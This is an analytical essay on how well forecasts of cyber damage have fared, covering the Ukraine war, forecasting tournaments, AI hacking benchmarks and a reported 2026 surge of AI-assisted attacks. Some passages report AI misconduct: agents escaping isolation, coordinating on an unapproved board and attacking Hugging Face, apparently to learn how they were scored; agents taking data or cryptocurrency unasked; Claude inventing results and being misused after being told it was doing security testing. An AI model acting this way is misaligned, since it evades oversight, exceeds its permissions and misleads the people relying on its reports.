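Another explanation is that Russia had too few hackers and tools, or couldn't coordinate them with its army. The fall in wiper attacks is good evidence of a shortage. Microsoft saw four new destructive programs in the first week of the war and none between early April and late June. Security researchers also noticed quicker, sloppier methods and more mistakes. Some analysts instead blamed the secrecy of the invasion plan, which may have left hackers little time to prepare. Bateman answers that the attacks should then have improved as the hackers caught up, but they were best at the start. He gives poor coordination moderate weight. Russia's forces coordinated badly in general, but closer coordination would have helped little once the hackers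 had run short of tools.

Maschmeyer gives a more general reason for such shortages. Attackers want to act quickly, do a lot of damage and control where it falls, but they usually have to give up some of one to get more of another. NotPetya did enormous damage but spread beyond the hackers' control, even disrupting Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. A few months later the same hackers released BadRabbit, which they had designed to spread less, and it did very little damage. In a fast-moving war, hackers also have less time to study each target.

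Ukraine's defenders and their foreign helpers also deserve some of the credit. Amazon and other companies helped move government data to servers abroad, Microsoft's software spotted wipers that nobody had seen before, and SpaceX sent Starlink satellite terminals. The failed grid attack in April is the clearest case of defenders stopping something serious. Most of the other evidence comes from Ukraine's government, which needed to keep up morale and foreign support, and from the companies, which were advertising their products. Bateman still rates much of this help highly because of its scale.

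Finally, Russia may have avoided destroying Ukrainian networks so that it could keep its access for spying or later use. Its hackers probably did spend most of their effort on spying during the war. But if Russia had been holding back, its attacks should have started small and grown as the war dragged on. Instead they started large and shrank, and Russian forces were bombing data centres and broadcast towers at the same time. Restraint better explains the quiet in NATO countries, where Russia had a strong reason not to bring new enemies into the war, though nobody outside the Kremlin can confirm that motive.

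### Adaptive defence and attackers' motives

The war helps explain why forecasts of cyber damage have often been too high. Forecasters tend to look at what attackers can do and assume that everything else stays the same. Total damage depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the harm each success does. Ukraine's emergency response team counted 1,123 attacks in the first six months of the war, three times the earlier rate. If the share that succeeded had fallen from 30% to 10% (invented numbers), total damage would have stayed the same, but someone who looked only at the number of attacks would have forecast three times the damage.

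That would be adaptive defence, as when insurers responded to ransomware by demanding better security from customers. Once an attack has given defenders a copy of a wiper, they can update their software to detect it and share what they learned, so the attacker has to write a new one. The first grid attack, in 2015, caused an outage of up to six hours. The second, in 2016, caused one of 75 minutes, and the one in April 2022 caused none.

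Extending that trend would be a mistake, because the attack in September 2022 worked. Attackers also adapt, and Lawfare suggests that Russian hackers have increasingly combined hacking with older methods of subversion. Long exposure to attacks isn't enough to protect a country. Bateman notes that if it were, state hackers everywhere would be getting worse at attacking their favourite targets, and they don't seem to be. Ukraine also had years of foreign investment, then a surge of free help from some of the world's most capable companies. A later Carnegie Endowment paper warns that this support, the experience of Ukraine's defenders and Russia's peculiar approach to cyber warfare may not be repeated elsewhere.

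The warnings before the invasion may have helped prevent some of the damage they predicted. Britain and the United States sent teams to strengthen Ukraine's networks in December 2021 because they expected an attack. This is evidence that defenders changed their behaviour, but it is much less clear whether the change mattered. Bateman lists the importance of American and NATO cyber operations as "unknown" because so little about them is public.

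Forecasters have also paid too little attention to attackers' motives. An attacker needs the ability to do harm, a reason to do it and no better way to get the same result. Russia clearly met the first two conditions in Ukraine, but not the third. Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke, in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022), distinguish between cyberattacks that replace military force and those that support it. The Stuxnet worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, damaged Iran's nuclear programme and made Israeli air strikes less necessary. A country that is already bombing has less use for a substitute. If so, the risk of a severe cyberattack could be greater in a crisis short of war than after fighting begins, which is the opposite of what some people expected.

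Kallberg (2021) made a related argument in *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor* a year before the invasion. A state that found a flaw big enough to cripple America could use it only once, so it would save the flaw for a major strategic purpose. But criminals and vandals search the same systems, and one of them would probably find the flaw and use it first for something smaller. The first point is a reason to expect few attacks in peacetime, but not in a crisis. The second assumes that criminals are about as good as states at finding such flaws, which is doubtful for the most difficult ones.

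### The White Hat tournament

The White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament, a public contest on Metaculus, ran from 2022 until 1 June 2023 and included some questions about the war. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions that got a definite answer, 30 resolved "no". The only "yes" was on whether the United States would accuse Russia of trying to influence the 2022 midterm elections with disinformation. The other questions included whether the 2022 men's football World Cup and a popular identity verification service would be attacked, and neither was.

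Brooks and colleagues compared the results with the site's usual accuracy, using its log score (higher is better, and a 50% forecast scores 0). The "community" score uses the median of everyone's forecasts, while the "Metaculus" score gives more weight to forecasters with a good record.

| Average log score | White Hat | All Metaculus questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, community | 0.43 | 0.29 |
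| Yes-or-no questions, Metaculus | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Numerical questions, community | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Numerical questions, Metaculus | 0.75 | 1.44 |

On yes-or-no questions, the crowd did about 50% better than usual and the weighted forecast about 90% better. But the questions may simply have been easy. Someone who answered 3% to all 31 would have had a Brier score of about 0.03 and a log score of about 0.79, comfortably ahead of both the crowd and the weighted forecast. (The comparison is slightly rough, because the published averages include a 32nd question that began as a numerical one.)

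A constant forecast of 3% looks so good partly because of hindsight. If four questions had resolved "yes" instead of one, it would have scored only 0.31. Still, a newcomer could have guessed in advance that most of the unusual events in the questions wouldn't happen within a year or so.

The scores also suggest that the crowd expected too many dramatic events. A forecaster who gave every actual outcome a 67% chance would score 0.43 (2^(0.43 − 1) = 0.67). Nearly all the outcomes were "no", so this is like giving each event a one in three chance when only about one in thirty happened. A few bad misses may have lowered the average, so the typical forecast was probably better. The crowd was on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 31 questions, but it would have scored better overall with lower probabilities.

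On the five numerical questions, which asked for an amount or a date, the crowd scored about half as well as usual. These scores use a different scale from the others, on which a perfect forecast can earn about 6. With only five questions, one or two hard ones could account for the gap. But numerical questions are a better test of skill, because a forecaster can't do well on them just by assuming that nothing unusual will happen.

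Several of the six unresolved questions failed because a company had stopped publishing a number. Emsisoft stopped reporting what share of ransomware attacks came from a family called STOP/Djvu, Microsoft stopped reporting the average price of a ransomware kit, and Proofpoint stopped reporting how many organisations suffered at least ten successful phishing attacks in a year. The six are 14% of the tournament's 43 questions, compared with about 8% for other Metaculus questions. If the true rate were 8%, the chance of six or more failures would be about one in eight, so the difference could be bad luck. But anyone forecasting trends in cybercrime faces this problem, because companies own most of the data and can stop publishing it.

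### Do security professionals forecast better?

Brooks and colleagues recommended that a future tournament recruit industry experts as a comparison group. Without one, nobody could tell whether the crowd knew more or less than the professionals. Brooks and colleagues also saw some sign that people with more experience on Metaculus did better than newcomers, which would suggest that forecasting practice helps.

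Chenette's master's thesis, *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*, compared the judgements of security professionals with those of other information technology workers. Security firms publish predictions every year on the premise that their staff are better able to foresee what will happen, and Chenette noted that nobody had tested this. After analysing 20 surveys, he could not support the claim that the two groups' judgements differed.

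That is weaker than a finding that the two groups are equally accurate. Small or noisy surveys can miss a real difference, and similar answers don't show how accurate either group was. The other group also worked with computers, so the result is little evidence of how security professionals compare with the general public. But it does mean that anyone who wants a forecast believed because its author works in security should have to show that such work makes forecasts more accurate. Experts who have analyzed a particular worm, as F-Secure's staff had with Conficker, deserve much more trust about that worm than about the next year's attacks in general.

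### Back-testing

Forecasters can learn something about a statistical model's accuracy without waiting years by back-testing it. They hide the most recent data, make a forecast from the rest, and compare it with what happened. *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts*, by the research firm Cyentia, back-tests a model that estimates how likely an organisation is to have a security incident in the coming year. Cyentia fitted the model three times, to data ending in June 2021, June 2022 and June 2023.

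| Data ended in | How the forecast did |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Best of the three |
| June 2022 | Predicted a rise, but missed how steep it was |
| June 2023 | Caught up with the growth, but may have missed a later flattening |

All three outcomes fell within the model's confidence intervals, the ranges it gave for where the true figure would probably lie. This is encouraging, but a model can pass this test by giving very wide ranges, and three forecasts are too few to judge the model by. If each range had only a 50% chance of containing the true figure, all three would still do so one time in eight. A back-test is also easier than a real forecast, because the modeller may already know roughly what happened and can choose a method that fits.

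The model's pattern of errors is probably more useful to know than the fact that it passed. It did well while the trend continued but was late when the trend changed, first when growth sped up and then perhaps when it slowed. Most models that extend a trend have this weakness. An insurer setting next year's prices can tolerate it, since it can correct them a year later. But the model would be little help to someone who wants early warning of a sudden jump in attacks, until the jump was already in the data.

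## 2018 to 2025: early forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

Cyentia could back-test its model because organisations had recorded security incidents for years, but the first people to forecast AI-enabled attacks had no such record. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had 26 authors from universities, AI companies, security firms and think tanks. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, but they expected such attacks soon.

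"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) argued mainly that AI would save attackers labour. A criminal can send one crude email to a million people, nearly all of whom will ignore it, or spend hours researching a single victim and write something convincing. Software that did the research and writing would let criminals send convincing messages in bulk. The security firm ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and many targets clicked on the link in them.

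Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their list of malicious uses covers the period up to February 2023. They said the examples weren't "definitive forecasts", and they expected more attacks only if defenders failed to prepare. The list is therefore closer to a set of scenarios than a dated forecast, but it is specific enough to compare with later events.

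In a survey at the 2017 Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. No widely accepted case of an AI-enabled attack had appeared by the deadline, but the forecast cannot be scored because a phishing email written by software looks much like one written by a person.

In the 2018 report's most dramatic cyber scenario, criminals use AI to find new software flaws and infect hundreds of millions of devices with a fictional ransomware worm called WannaLaugh. Tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. If 20 million people paid, the ransoms alone would total €6 billion.

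### The first documented cases

The early cases were frauds. In 2019 a British energy company lost €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like the head of its parent company, and its insurer believed the caller had used a cloned voice. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake. The 2018 report had suggested that chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video chat.

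In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Claude helped with the break-ins, analysed the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. If 17 victims had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the level C threshold of about a billion dollars. Anthropic also described someone who sold ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write the software without Claude's help.

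In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

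That percentage warrants caution. The hackers may have made the hardest decisions themselves, so their small share of the work could have required most of the skill. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the addresses the attackers used, that would have let other defenders check its account. It also sells AI for cyber defence, so it could gain from overstating AI's role, although admitting that spies had misused its product could also hurt its reputation.

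Claude's mistakes also limited the automation. It overstated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, treats such errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous operations. The case is good evidence that AI could carry out much of an intrusion in 2025, but weak evidence that it could complete one without human help.

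### How the 2018 list fared

Two assessments by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) help date the other items on the list. In January 2024, the NCSC stated in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that ransomware gangs and others were already using AI for reconnaissance, phishing and coding. By May 2025, according to its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, attackers were "almost certainly" also using AI to find and exploit software flaws.

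| Use on the 2018 list | Early public evidence |
|---|---|
| Tailored phishing and fake conversations | By early 2024 |
| Finding software flaws | Attackers by May 2025, defenders before 2018 |
| AI that carries out much of the hacking | The extortion and espionage cases of 2025 |
| Crowds of human-like bots that overwhelm a website | No clear case by the end of 2025 |
| Automating criminals' chores, such as talking to ransomware victims | Partly, in the 2025 extortion case |
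| Choosing victims by wealth and willingness to pay | Partly, in the same case, where AI helped to set the ransoms |
| Attacking AI systems, for example by corrupting their training data | Around 2018, when spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter |
| Copying a private AI model by sending it queries | Researchers recovered part of a commercial model in 2024 |

The list was mostly right about what attackers would use AI for, but most of the evidence appeared one to three years after the five-year forecast period ended. Some attackers probably started earlier without anyone noticing, so its timing may have been better than it looks. Nothing close to WannaLaugh, Brundage and colleagues' most dramatic illustration of the damage, had happened by the end of 2025.

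### The NCSC's graded claims

The NCSC's 2024 assessment is easier to score because it covered a stated two-year period and used probability terms with fixed meanings. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* defines "almost certain" as about 95% or more, "highly likely" as 80% to 90%, "likely" as 55% to 75%, "realistic possibility" as 40% to just under 50%, and "unlikely" as 25% to 35%.

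| Claim made in January 2024 | Stated chance | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | The NCSC later said it had, but nobody measured the increase | Probably a hit |
| AI will make reconnaissance and phishing more effective and harder to detect | Almost certain | Attackers adopted it widely for both | Hit |
| Criminals' use of AI to break in will add to the ransomware threat | Likely | Criminals used AI, but its share of the threat is unknown | Probably a hit |
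| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | No clear public case by the end of 2024 | On the right side of 50% |
| Only already capable attackers will get help with malware and exploits | Highly likely | A seller with little skill used Claude to write ransomware | Probably a miss |
| AI will shorten the time defenders have to install patches | Highly likely | The time shrank to days, but AI's part in this is unclear | Cannot be scored |
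| Some states hold enough malware to train an AI to evade detection | Realistic possibility | Secret | Cannot be scored |

The first claim was easy to fulfil, because any increase would count. The main evidence that it came true is from the NCSC itself. In late 2024, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* repeated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. The 2024 assessment had also suggested that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI successfully. That is a poor test, since attacks could increase for many other reasons.

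The ransomware seller is a probable miss only for the text of the NCSC's assessment, which expected any help with malware to go to people who were already capable. The summary table gave novices a "moderate uplift" from a low base, which fits the case. One miss wouldn't show poor calibration anyway, because one or two in ten "highly likely" claims should turn out wrong.

The NCSC made a more important mistake about what would hold attackers back. It thought sophisticated attacks would depend on good data for training specialised AI, which would favour states with large collections of malware. The spies in Anthropic's account instead used a general-purpose commercial model. The NCSC also expected AI to give even the most capable states only minimal help with lateral movement (spreading between computers inside a network). Claude did some of that work in the espionage campaign, four months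 before the forecast's two-year period ended.

The NCSC had assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative" AI, and warned that one could change its conclusions about malware and zero-days. The caveat was sensible, but the NCSC did not define what would count as a breakthrough. Defenders of the assessment could therefore blame any underestimate on an unexpected advance that critics considered ordinary progress.

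In 2025 the NCSC shifted its emphasis from phishing to software flaws. It called AI-assisted research into flaws "highly likely" to be the most significant development, and its boldest claim was that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was "unlikely to 2027". The 2025 espionage campaign didn't refute this, because people still made some of the decisions. By April 2026 models from two companies had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). The NCSC's wording leaves open whether success in a simulation counts as "development". If it does, the claim already looks wrong, but it may still hold if only an attack on a real, defended network counts.

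Other claims from 2025 are on course to come true. The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable more states and criminals to break into systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that by mid-2026 the best freely downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking tasks. The NCSC also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which is good advice but makes it hard to count any later surprise against the assessment.

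### Forecasts of what AI could do

Forecasts of capability are easier to score than forecasts of attacks, because companies and researchers publish test results. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, made up of subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

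| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, but their forecasts were still not good. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four results are also related, because the same period of fast progress in language models produced them all.

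Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no relation to how much long-run risk they saw, so the results are no guide to whose fears about AI to trust. Forecasters also did not underestimate technological progress in general. They expected machines to be capturing 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually were.

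Forecasters made a similar error in an earlier experiment, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress on MATH and some other benchmarks was at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

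Neither exercise reported results for hacking. The best record of hacking forecasts concerns Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional competitions in which players break into programs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. Their median forecast for the best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 62%, but the actual score was 82%, their largest miss on the survey's five benchmarks.

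| Forecast of the best Cybench score around the end of 2025 | When made | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | November 2024 to January 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Statistical trend, with strong efforts to get the most out of each model | February 2025 | 66% | 82% |
| "AI 2027" scenario | April 2025 | 80% | 82% |

Some of the survey's error arose because the organisers told forecasters that the best score so far was 35%. A US government test had already recorded 45%, as AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) admits. Epoch AI found two more reasons in the forecasters' comments. Many didn't extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

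Extending the trend wasn't enough either. In the second row, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted a score of 90% around December 2026, with a range from April 2026 to April 2029. Researchers who measure the trend have had to keep revising their estimates. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it lowered its estimate to 4.7 months.

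Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that one of its models had reached at least a "medium" level of cybersecurity risk. The median forecast was 60%, and OpenAI did report this, giving a Brier score of 0.16. A group of ten students on Metaculus put the probability at 90%. On Cybench, the last estimate from nine Metaculus forecasters was 82.6%, almost exactly right. But anyone who forecasts shortly before a deadline has seen most of the year's results, so the small groups weren't necessarily more skilful.

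None of these questions were about whether anyone would use AI in an attack. OpenAI's risk level is the company's own judgement of its model, and a model can score highly on Cybench without anyone being harmed.

### What "AI 2027" got right about hacking

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI progress up to the end of 2027. The group called the story its best guess and said it was aiming for accuracy, so we can fairly score the numbers behind it as forecasts. The hacking numbers come from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025).

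Dean's forecast of 80% on Cybench was very close, though the comparison is inexact because Dean meant the best model inside a leading company and allowed up to ten attempts at each task. Dean also forecast that by December 2025 AI would succeed at half of the hacking tasks that take a top team of five people 50 minutes, or about four hours of work in total. In early 2026 the best models succeeded at half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The tests differ too much for a firm verdict, but the forecast was at least in the right range.

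The story also has a leading company train "a good hacker" in late 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged that AI had become very good at helping human hackers, but that its ability to hack alone was unclear. That seems fair, and it fits the espionage case. The paper also found that AI progress overall had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, so hacking was one of the story's better forecasts.

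Dean predicted hardly any harm in 2025, with the US and China each slowing the other's AI research by less than 1% through cyberattacks. No such sabotage has come to light. The serious attacks in the story start in 2027, when China steals a leading American model and an AI becomes able to hack into servers and copy itself there.

### Did the two kinds of forecast err in opposite directions?

Some evidence suggests that people underestimate what AI can do. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament and Steinhardt's experiment were too low, as were two of the three Cybench forecasts in the table. These results don't show that people also overestimate the harm AI will cause.

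However, respondents to the 2025 survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the best result was about 81%. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in that survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high. The Cybench forecasts are also little more than one piece of evidence, because they were all judged against a single score.

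The second half of the claim has much less support. Hardly any forecasts of harm from AI-enabled attacks gave both a number and a date. Forrester's forecast of what deepfakes would cost businesses in 2020 did, but it cannot be scored. The NCSC correctly expected more harm without saying how much, and Dean correctly expected almost no harm of one particular kind. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of every forecast missing the same way would fall below 5% only with six or more independent forecasts, and there are not that many to count.

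Older forecasts of cyber catastrophe, such as those by the Pew respondents and Gartner, were mostly too high. But different people made those forecasts, and the attacks they predicted had nothing to do with AI, so the forecasts aren't evidence that the same forecaster makes both mistakes. The 2025 survey is better evidence, because the same people forecast both test scores and effects on the world. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem (forecast 2%, actual about 0.6%) and underestimated the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies (forecast $16 billion, actual $30.4 billion).

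Evidence of harm also arrives more slowly than evidence of capability. A company can publish a benchmark score on the day it releases a model, but a victim may take months to notice a theft and may never learn whether AI was involved. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool. A forecast of harm can therefore look too high at its deadline and less so a year later. The forecasts in this section all predate the surge of AI-assisted attacks in 2026.

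## 2026: a surge of AI-assisted attacks and forecasts still open

In March 2026, three well-known security experts, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, gave an alarming outlook for the next two years in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026). They thought that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, that attackers were getting quicker at turning flaws into working attacks, and that most organisations weren't prepared. "Insane" is too vague to score when the two years end in March 2028, but their reasons were specific, and events in the rest of 2026 tested them.

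### From April to November

In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Its Glasswing programme let the partners use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and fix flaws in widely used software. OpenAI set up a similar programme called Daybreak, and Google one called Fairwind. Attar and Habib explain that the companies wanted to use the "defender's window", the period when their own models are clearly better at hacking than models anyone can download.

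The programmes found a record number of flaws, but maintainers still had to fix them. Volunteers and nonprofits with little money maintain much of the open-source software the internet runs on. Developers were also using AI to write new code, with new bugs, faster than anyone could check it. Free-to-download models that were good at hacking came out that summer. Attar and Habib call the head start that defenders had until then a "one-time gift" and doubt that defenders will get another.

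On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". This is sensible advice, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it doesn't describe an event. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), sounds more like a dated forecast, but it is odd because spies and criminals had already used AI in attacks in 2025.

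Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a similar warning that month. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The Free Press Journal quotes him as saying that the best models now posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, with possible disruption of financial systems and critical infrastructure.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack. The agents got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety filters for the test (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated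 on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

This break-in counts against the NCSC's 2025 judgement that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", because the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, without OpenAI asking them to. Defenders of the judgement can reply that a leading laboratory with its filters off and plenty of computing power is very different from a criminal gang. It is unclear from the NCSC's wording whether that difference matters.

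CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that on 27 August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Cirrone (2026), in *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, summarises the letter as forecasting more advanced attacks within "a matter of months". Attacks surged within about two months, so the forecast was right about the direction, but almost any increase would have fitted it, and several of the companies that signed sell both the AI models and the defences.

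In September, researchers at Google and Anthropic described state hackers and criminals using groups of AI agents to automate attacks. A team at the security firm Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over people's WeChat accounts, read their private messages and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. The worm was a research demonstration, but it matters because the five costliest events on Johansmeyer's list of large cyber losses were all worms.

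### "Black October"

Security professionals called the next month "Black October". Its most widespread problem was php2shell, a pair of flaws that had gone unnoticed for about ten years in PHP, a programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that on 21 October the American agency CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit them. On 26 October, CISA added them to its catalogue of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Attacks had therefore begun no later than five days after CISA's first statement.

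Several European governments had already taken websites offline on 21 October, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. That was disruptive but probably wise, since the attacks came within days.

On 29 October hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Claims Journal mentions the theft alongside breaches that people attributed to AI, but does not describe AI's role in it. Attackers also targeted supermarket freezers that autumn. Computer-controlled freezers are operational technology, though far less dangerous than the trains and water systems in Panetta's 2012 speech.

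People also used the name "Black October" for incidents that had little in common with these attacks. Some came from human error. In one incident, a Claude model working on a statistics project at Anthropic collected vote totals from a public State of Georgia website without anyone asking it to. In another, an OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet to pay fees for a coding task, but the coins were on a test network and had little value. These incidents are worrying signs about how well companies control their agents, but they did almost no damage, and counting them as attacks would exaggerate the surge.

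### The November outages

In mid-November Microsoft's services failed worldwide, Chase customers had trouble with their accounts, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights. Many people suspected a coordinated attack. VandeHei and Allen write that most of the malfunctions seem to have come from organisations trying to secure their systems against future attacks. But the Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reports that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Officials publicly attributed only one outage to patching, the one at the National Security Agency.

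If patching did cause some of these failures, those failures were a side effect of the warnings about AI. Organisations that rush out fixes have less time to test them, and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed how much harm a faulty update can do. But slower patching would leave more systems open to attack, and nobody has good enough data to say which risk is greater.

Attar and Habib of Bridgewater wrote the day after the Microsoft failure that investors should pay attention to big outages even without knowing whether attackers were involved, because waiting for certainty would mean reacting too late. That may be a good rule for an investor who can sell quickly and buy back later, but it is a bad one for scoring a forecast, because a botched update would count as an attack.

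Later that month, a real attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which took its online services down as a precaution. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department confirmed on 28 November that the attack was deliberate. The services were still down on 1 December, but the government kept paying pensions and benefits. Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) reports that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure.

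### How large was the surge?

The broadest count comes from Reuters, which surveyed 16 companies, mostly firms that help hacked organisations recover. Eleven gave comparable figures for October.

| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times the number a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Up by around two-thirds on a year earlier or a similar period |
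| LevelBlue | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos and Huntress | Flat on a year earlier |

The median rise is a little over 60%, excluding Cisco, which used a different comparison. All of these firms stand to gain from a sense of emergency, yet their results differ, and some reported no increase. This is fairly good evidence that most were reporting what they saw.

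Reports of demand for incident response are more dramatic. Guy Segal, who runs Sygnia, said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. He also described a ransomware gang that told a victim trying to pay, "We are too busy currently." The consultancy GuidePoint saw a fivefold rise in calls from regular customers for response teams, and the cloud security company Wiz saw a threefold rise in requests to investigate suspected breaches.

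Requests for help can grow much faster than attacks. If 100 organisations need help after an attack and each has to call three firms to find one with spare staff, the industry receives 300 requests for 100 attacks. The number of cases that firms accept can understate the increase, because a fully booked firm can't take on more. The true increase probably lies between the two measures, but overlapping customers make it hard to be more exact.

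An increase in attacks also doesn't necessarily mean more serious ones. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 said that lower-level intrusions were spiking while the number of severe incidents his company handled held steady, and he was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. At Sophos, the number of incidents was flat but billable hours rose 23%, which could mean each case had become harder. None of these figures measures losses in dollars, and insurers usually need months to settle large claims.

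### Bridgewater's measurements

Bridgewater built its own history of cyber incidents from public disclosures, news reports and company filings. Attar and Habib report that both the number of incidents and the share known to involve AI have "skyrocketed". This approach covers far more organisations than one response firm's records do, but its counts are also affected by how much attention AI hacks get. When newspapers are looking for AI hacks, reporters will find more of them and victims will be more willing to blame AI.

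The counts for the most recent months also include Bridgewater's estimate of incidents that aren't public yet, because victims often disclose a breach weeks or months later. As a hypothetical example, if Bridgewater assumed that half of October's incidents were public by mid-November, it would double the count. If the publicity had made victims report faster, so that 80% were already public, the estimate would be 60% too high (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). This problem affects any series that corrects for late reports, and it is worst when reporting habits are changing.

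Attar and Habib also found that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from a month to 11 days. This may be partly a statistical illusion. A flaw disclosed in October and first exploited the following March can't appear in an average calculated in November, so averages for recently disclosed flaws will look short even if nothing has changed. How much this matters depends on whether Bridgewater grouped the flaws by date of disclosure or date of attack. The php2shell attacks, which began within five days, are consistent with a real speed-up.

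The increase in zero-days is harder to explain away. Attar and Habib found that the number in use had roughly doubled since the release of the first open-source models with real hacking ability. They took the exploited flaws from CISA's public catalogue, so others can check the count. Part of the increase could still be due to defenders getting better at noticing attacks.

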